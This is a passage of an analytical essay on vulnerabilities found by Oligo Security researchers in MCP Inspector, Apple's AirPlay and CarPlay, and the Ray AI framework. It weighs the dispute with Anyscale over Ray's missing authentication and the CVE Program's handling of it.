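Lumelsky opens his post by writing that Oligo's report led to the CVE. But according to the timeline further down, Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April 2025, and Anthropic replied that another researcher had reported it on 26 March and that a fix was under way. GitLab's entry credits Rémy Marot, who has an email address at the security company Tenable and was presumably that researcher. Oligo seems to have found the flaw independently, but second. Its main contribution may have been demonstrating the attack from a public website, unless Marot's report already covered that.

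Version 0.14.1 creates a secret token that the Inspector's web page sends with its requests and that a malicious site does not have. The proxy also checks which website a request comes from. These checks work even in a browser that still allows requests to 0.0.0.0. The public CVE entry appeared on 13 June 2025, eleven weeks after the first report.

### AirBorne and CarPlay

The research on 0.0.0.0 Day also led the team to AirPlay, Apple's system for streaming sound and video to televisions, speakers and computers. While scanning for programs that a web page might reach, the researchers noticed that most devices on Oligo's internal network had AirPlay's port open. Many AirPlay commands worked without permission.

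Oligo Security reported 23 flaws to Apple under the name AirBorne. Apple fixed all of them but assigned only 17 CVEs, sometimes grouping several flaws under one CVE and giving others none. One flaw without a CVE let an attacker on the same network log out a Mac's user by opening video streams until a system service failed.

Two of the flaws together let an attacker take over a Mac on the same network without any action by its owner, provided the Mac was set to allow AirPlay connections from anyone on that network. One was a memory error, in which AirPlay kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. The other let the attacker skip the step where the user has to click "Accept". A hijacked Mac could then attack another. Under the default setting, the attacker needed a different pair of flaws and one click from the user.

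Speakers and receivers from other manufacturers were easier targets. They use Apple's AirPlay software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, which contained a buffer overflow, CVE-2025-24132. In a buffer overflow, a program writes incoming data past the end of the space reserved for it and may overwrite the data that determines what runs next. According to Oligo, attackers could exploit this flaw under any settings, without the user clicking anything.

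Apple and Oligo describe the severity of CVE-2025-24132 very differently. Apple's *About the security content of AirPlay audio SDK 2.7.1* (2025) lists only "unexpected app termination", a crash, as the effect. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-24132* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a medium score of 6.5. Oligo reports that it took over several devices with full administrator rights. Oligo's account is more convincing, because a buffer overflow often causes only a crash until somebody does the extra work of turning it into a takeover, and Oligo demonstrated its attack at conferences. But Oligo withheld the full technical details, which made the attack harder for outsiders to check.

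The Hacker News (2025) attributes the AirBorne research to Uri Katz, Lumelsky and Elbaz. *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.4* (2025) credits Katz alone for eight AirPlay flaws, while Apple credits CVE-2025-24132 to Oligo's research team as a whole. Lumelsky clearly took part, but Apple's credits suggest that Katz found most of the flaws.

The follow-up research, "Pwn My Ride", applied the SDK flaw to CarPlay, which shows an iPhone's apps on a car's screen. With wireless CarPlay, the phone and the car first connect over Bluetooth. The car then gives the phone the password to its Wi-Fi network, and AirPlay runs over that network. The phone checks that the car's system is genuine, but the car doesn't check the phone. An attacker nearby could therefore pose as an iPhone, get the password and exploit the flaw.

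The attack is easier in some cars than in others. Oligo Security found that many systems connect over Bluetooth without a PIN, so the attack needs no action by the driver. Other systems show a PIN on the screen, which the attacker has to see, and wired CarPlay requires physical access. In the abstract of his German OWASP Day talk, Lumelsky makes the broader claim that the team managed to exploit "all devices running CarPlay". The consequences Oligo lists include distracting the driver with pictures or sound, listening to conversations and tracking the car's location, but not controlling the steering or brakes.

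Apple gave manufacturers the repaired SDK on 31 March 2025 and the CarPlay update on 4 April. Each car maker then had to adapt and test the fix for its own systems, and many cars can install it only at a dealership or from a USB stick. When Oligo published the CarPlay research later that year, it knew of no car maker that had applied the fix. heise online's *AirPlay gap still exists in countless CarPlay cars* also reported surprisingly few updates.

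## Who should secure AI software: Lumelsky's position and the maintainers' reply

Apple accepted that AirPlay had flaws and repaired them, though the repairs were slow to reach cars. Anyscale, by contrast, believed Ray's missing login needed no repair, because whoever installs Ray has to keep strangers away from it. Lumelsky has argued since 2024 that this expects too much of the people who install AI software. He has made this argument mostly in texts he wrote with colleagues, so the position is equally theirs.

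### Why Lumelsky and his colleagues do not rely on users

Lumelsky, Kaplan and Elbaz wrote in their March 2024 report for Oligo Security that "AI experts are NOT security experts." People choose Ray because it needs little Python and almost no configuration, and they may never read its documentation on networks before running it with the default settings. In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz repeated the point, citing a second attack campaign. Users often ignored the advice to keep Ray on a closed network, and attackers exploited "the assumption that users would self-secure their clusters".

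*Shadow Vulnerabilities in AI*, an essay on Oligo Security's blog, generalizes the argument. It argues that AI practitioners have a culture of "velocity over security" and that a clean scanner report can falsely reassure their companies. The shadow vulnerabilities it describes include dangerous settings mentioned only in the documentation, features whose safe use the maintainers leave to the user, and legitimate functions that attackers can misuse, such as the one in SnakeYAML that builds objects from a settings file.

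That covers a great deal, and some of the examples fit badly. The essay includes ShellTorch, although its main flaw has a CVE with a critical score. It also includes Jinja2, a library that fills in templates for web pages. Applications that use Jinja2 become vulnerable when their developers put a visitor's text into the template itself, a mistake that Jinja2's maintainers can't fix for them. The essay also describes shadow vulnerabilities as often unknown to the maintainers and, a little later, as frequently known to them but left unpatched. Both happen, but maintainers who already know about a flaw and disagree need persuading rather than a bug report.

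The essay recommends monitoring software while it runs, confining open-source libraries to a sandbox (a restricted environment where they can do little damage), and paying more attention to security throughout development. Lumelsky and Nitzan Mousseri also gave a talk on the subject. According to Class Central's *Shadow Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Data Stacks*, they recommended safer file formats such as SafeTensors, which stores a model's numbers without code, and showed how to find hidden weaknesses with eBPF and open-source tools.

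### Anyscale's case

Anyscale replied on 30 November 2023, two days after the CVE entry appeared. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) described Ray's core purpose as "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service".

Anyscale's response to another flaw that researchers reported that year illustrates its argument. A malformed web address could make the dashboard run code. Anyscale fixed this as a bug but denied that it was a vulnerability, because anyone who could send that address to the dashboard could already submit the same code as an ordinary job. On this view, the security boundary surrounds the whole cluster and everyone inside it is allowed to run anything, so the missing login is neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

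Ray's documentation is consistent with this. According to its *Security* page, Ray will run hidden malware just as it would run an experiment, so only trusted people should be able to reach it. The page makes "platform providers", who supply the machines and the network, responsible for providing a controlled network, and developers responsible for what they run on it.

Anyscale also worried that users might trust a login too much and expose clusters they would otherwise have kept on a closed network, a danger it called "the facade of security". But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as a second layer of defence.

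When Oligo reported the attacks in March 2024, Anyscale responded within about a day with a free tool for finding open ports. Its script lists the ports that Ray uses on a machine and has an outside server try to connect to them. Anyscale said that an all-clear does not prove that a cluster is closed, because a firewall may forward some other port to Ray. It also said that a warning shows only that something answered, which may not be Ray and may have its own login. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* called the tool "a new authentication tool" and reported that authentication would follow in Ray 2.11, but Anyscale had announced the port check for that version, not authentication.

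TechTarget also wrote that Anyscale "pushed back" on Oligo's findings. An Anyscale spokesperson had said that no customers had reported related malicious activity. But Anyscale's hosted clusters have authentication, and Oligo had said that its report did not concern Anyscale's paid products, so the two companies were talking about different machines.

The two sides were fairly polite to each other. The March 2024 report praised Anyscale's "transparency and responsiveness" over the five flaws. It also included Anyscale's explanation for the delay, which was that authentication was a known gap but was complex to add and might break existing installations.

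### Is a missing login a flaw or a design choice?

Lumelsky and Ray's maintainers agree on what Ray does but disagree about who is responsible when the network it runs on turns out not to be trusted. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the behaviour a design feature that is safe on a trusted network, and describe the attacks as exploiting "a configuration vulnerability at scale".

Anyscale's argument explains why Ray runs arbitrary code, but less convincingly why it should do so for anyone who asks. SSH, the standard program for controlling a remote machine, also runs whatever commands it receives, but it requires a password or key first. An internal tool can reasonably leave that check to the network, provided the maintainers' own instructions are consistent with that choice. Ray's official Kubernetes guide was not, since it set the dashboard to listen on 0.0.0.0. In *Securing the Ray clusters*, a thread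 on Ray's forum from before the change of plan, someone replied to a user that securing clusters "is up to users" and conceded that the subject needed more documentation.

A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, is even harder to reconcile with Anyscale's position, because it affected developers who had kept Ray off the internet. Ray on a laptop normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but a browser on that machine can send them too, as 0.0.0.0 Day had shown. Ray tried to recognise browsers by the User-Agent header, which identifies the program making a request. It rejected requests whose header began with "Mozilla", as the header does in all major browsers.

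Saglam's article for Anyscale, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), explains why this failed. Firefox and Safari, unlike Chrome, let a web page's code change the header. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, which had also worked against MCP Inspector. A developer who opened a malicious page, or merely saw a malicious advertisement, could lose control of their computer.

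OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Ray's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025) reproduces, blames the developers' "longstanding decision" not to put authentication on critical parts of Ray. Saglam credits "external researchers" with the discovery but doesn't name them, so it is unclear from his account whether Lumelsky was involved.

Here the boundary around the cluster had a hole that the user could hardly have known about. A token, a long secret password that programs send with each request, would have closed it, because a malicious page cannot read or guess the token. Saglam calls token authentication "a direct and effective control against this attack class".

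Ray's developers repaired the header check in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, but the browser problem came back in a milder form. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271*, versions up to 2.53.0 blocked browser requests that create or change things, but not those that delete them. A web page could therefore delete jobs or shut down a running service until version 2.54.0 fixed the flaw. Requiring a token would have blocked both routes of attack.

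Lumelsky and his co-authors have the better argument, and Anyscale has moved towards their position. Five days before Ray 2.52.0 came out, Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called the lack of a login "A Missing Layer in Ray's Security Story".

The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, has been more favourable to the company's original view. Version 2.52.0 introduced token authentication but left it off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered this default as a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, on the day of the release. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the report to the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and gives the vulnerability a score of 9.3.

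VulnCheck withdrew the entry on 2 December, six days after it was published, at the request of MITRE, which has a senior role in the CVE Program. The reason recorded in NVD was that the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A later revision added that it conflicted with the 2023 entry. This second reason is routine, since both entries describe the same missing login. The first gives software makers a lot of power, because a maker that says protection is someone else's job can then have reports of missing protection withdrawn. However, the 2023 entry, which faces the same objection, is still in the catalogue.

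### Did the disputed mark leave users unwarned?

The CVE Program marks an entry as disputed without deciding who is right. Lumelsky, Kaplan and Elbaz argued that scanners nevertheless ignore entries marked this way, so the people who most need a warning never get one. As evidence, they pointed to Google's database, which did not list the flaw in March 2024, and they opened an issue there to ask why. They did not publish a test of actual scanners, so it is unknown how many failed to report the flaw.

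The gap was real, but it cannot fully explain the break-ins. The first known one happened twelve weeks before the disputed entry existed. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, Google's database listed the flaw by November 2025, when the second campaign was well under way. Even a scanner that reported the flaw could not have recommended a fixed version, because none existed. The owner would still have had to read the documentation and change the network, as Anyscale had been asking all along.

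Users could also find warnings in Ray's documentation and in Anyscale's November 2023 post. Google Cloud told customers that Ray lacked built-in authentication and needed hardening. The "disputed" mark probably delayed the warning for companies that depend on scanners. It is less likely to have mattered to someone who copied a deployment file and never ran a scanner.

A June 2026 copy of the 2023 entry still has the mark. NVD now adds that customers with version 2.52.0 or later "can choose to use token authentication". The description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a scanner that checks only for those versions may not flag newer ones that run without a login. Leitschuh's rejected entry would have covered one newer version, 2.52.0, but NVD leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default.

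### Would a safer default have prevented the attacks?

Requiring a token would very likely have stopped most of the attacks in both campaigns, because the attackers submitted jobs to Ray dashboards that anyone could use. Ray would have refused those jobs, even on a cluster that was open to the internet. The attackers would have needed to steal a token or find another flaw for each victim, which is far more work than scanning the internet for open dashboards.

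Anyscale's hosted clusters, which had authentication, offer a rough comparison. The company said it knew of no customer reports of related attacks, but it is the only source, and these clusters probably differed from ordinary ones in other ways, such as network setup.

The worry about false confidence still has some basis. According to Ray's documentation, Ray sends the token unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption, so someone listening in on the network can copy it. The token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text, and a careless developer may publish it with source code. A cluster with a token is much safer than an open one, but it still shouldn't be on the public internet without encryption.

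A default also protects only people who install the version that contains it, which can take months. On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after CVE-2025-62593 was fixed, the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam confirmed that the listing was accurate and urged users of older versions to upgrade, but did not say how many victims there were. The affected versions did not have token authentication, so the listing does not mean that attackers had found a way past it.

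Anyscale took almost two years to deliver the authentication it had promised, and longer to make it the default. Saglam wrote in 2025 that it would ship as "an opt-out", but it shipped as an opt-in. The change to the default then came in stages:

| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 | Available, but off unless the user turns it on |
| 2.59 | On by default for many clusters on a single machine |
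| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

In version 2.59, a script that starts its own local cluster gets a token automatically, but if someone starts a cluster by hand and no token exists yet, Ray prints a warning and runs without a login. From version 2.61, Ray will not start in that case, according to its development documentation of late November 2026. It is unclear whether version 2.61 had been released by then, so ordinary users may not yet have had this safer default for multi-machine clusters, the main target of the ShadowRay attacks.

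The new default also shows that Anyscale's concern about breaking things was justified. A cluster now rejects any machine that lacks its shared token, and any program that tries to send it work or collect its performance figures without one. Ray still lets owners switch authentication off, and some will lose patience and do so. Misconfiguration will therefore persist, but only by the owner's choice. When authentication is off, Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

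Some platform providers secure Ray clusters themselves. In version 3.0 of its AI platform OpenShift AI, Red Hat automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster customers create. This is the division of labour Anyscale had in mind, in which the platform provider secures the boundary around the cluster. It works for customers who buy such a platform, but a small research group that rents a few bare machines has no provider to set up these protections.

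### The commercial interest behind the remedy

Oligo sells the monitoring that its posts recommend. The essay on shadow vulnerabilities ends with an advertisement for the company. Lumelsky and Elbaz also mention that Oligo's product was already protecting the customers who ran Ray.

This is a reason to be careful about the remedy, but it doesn't refute the evidence. Bishop Fox found the missing login without Oligo's help, and GitLab's login records support part of the account of the second campaign. Closing a port and turning on a token are both free, and either would have stopped the attackers before they ran anything. A monitoring tool has to recognise attackers after their program has started, which is difficult on Ray because it exists to run programs that its maintainers have never seen. A cryptocurrency miner may stand out, but a job that reads a dataset and copies it elsewhere can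 look like normal work.

Monitoring makes more sense where no simple fix is available. It might catch attacks through unreported flaws or through copied code like that in ShadowMQ. It could also help a company that can't upgrade an old version quickly. The essay gives no figures on how often monitoring catches such attacks.

Oligo's researchers also recommended free measures. In 2024 they advised users to put Ray behind a firewall and add authorization to the dashboard's port, and in 2025 they recommended following Ray's security guidelines and using an open-source tool to check a cluster's configuration.

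Anyscale has a commercial interest too. It sells a hosted version of Ray that had a login years before the free version did, and reports of hijacked open-source clusters make the paid service look more attractive. There is no evidence that this interest influenced its decision, and the technical difficulties it cited were real.
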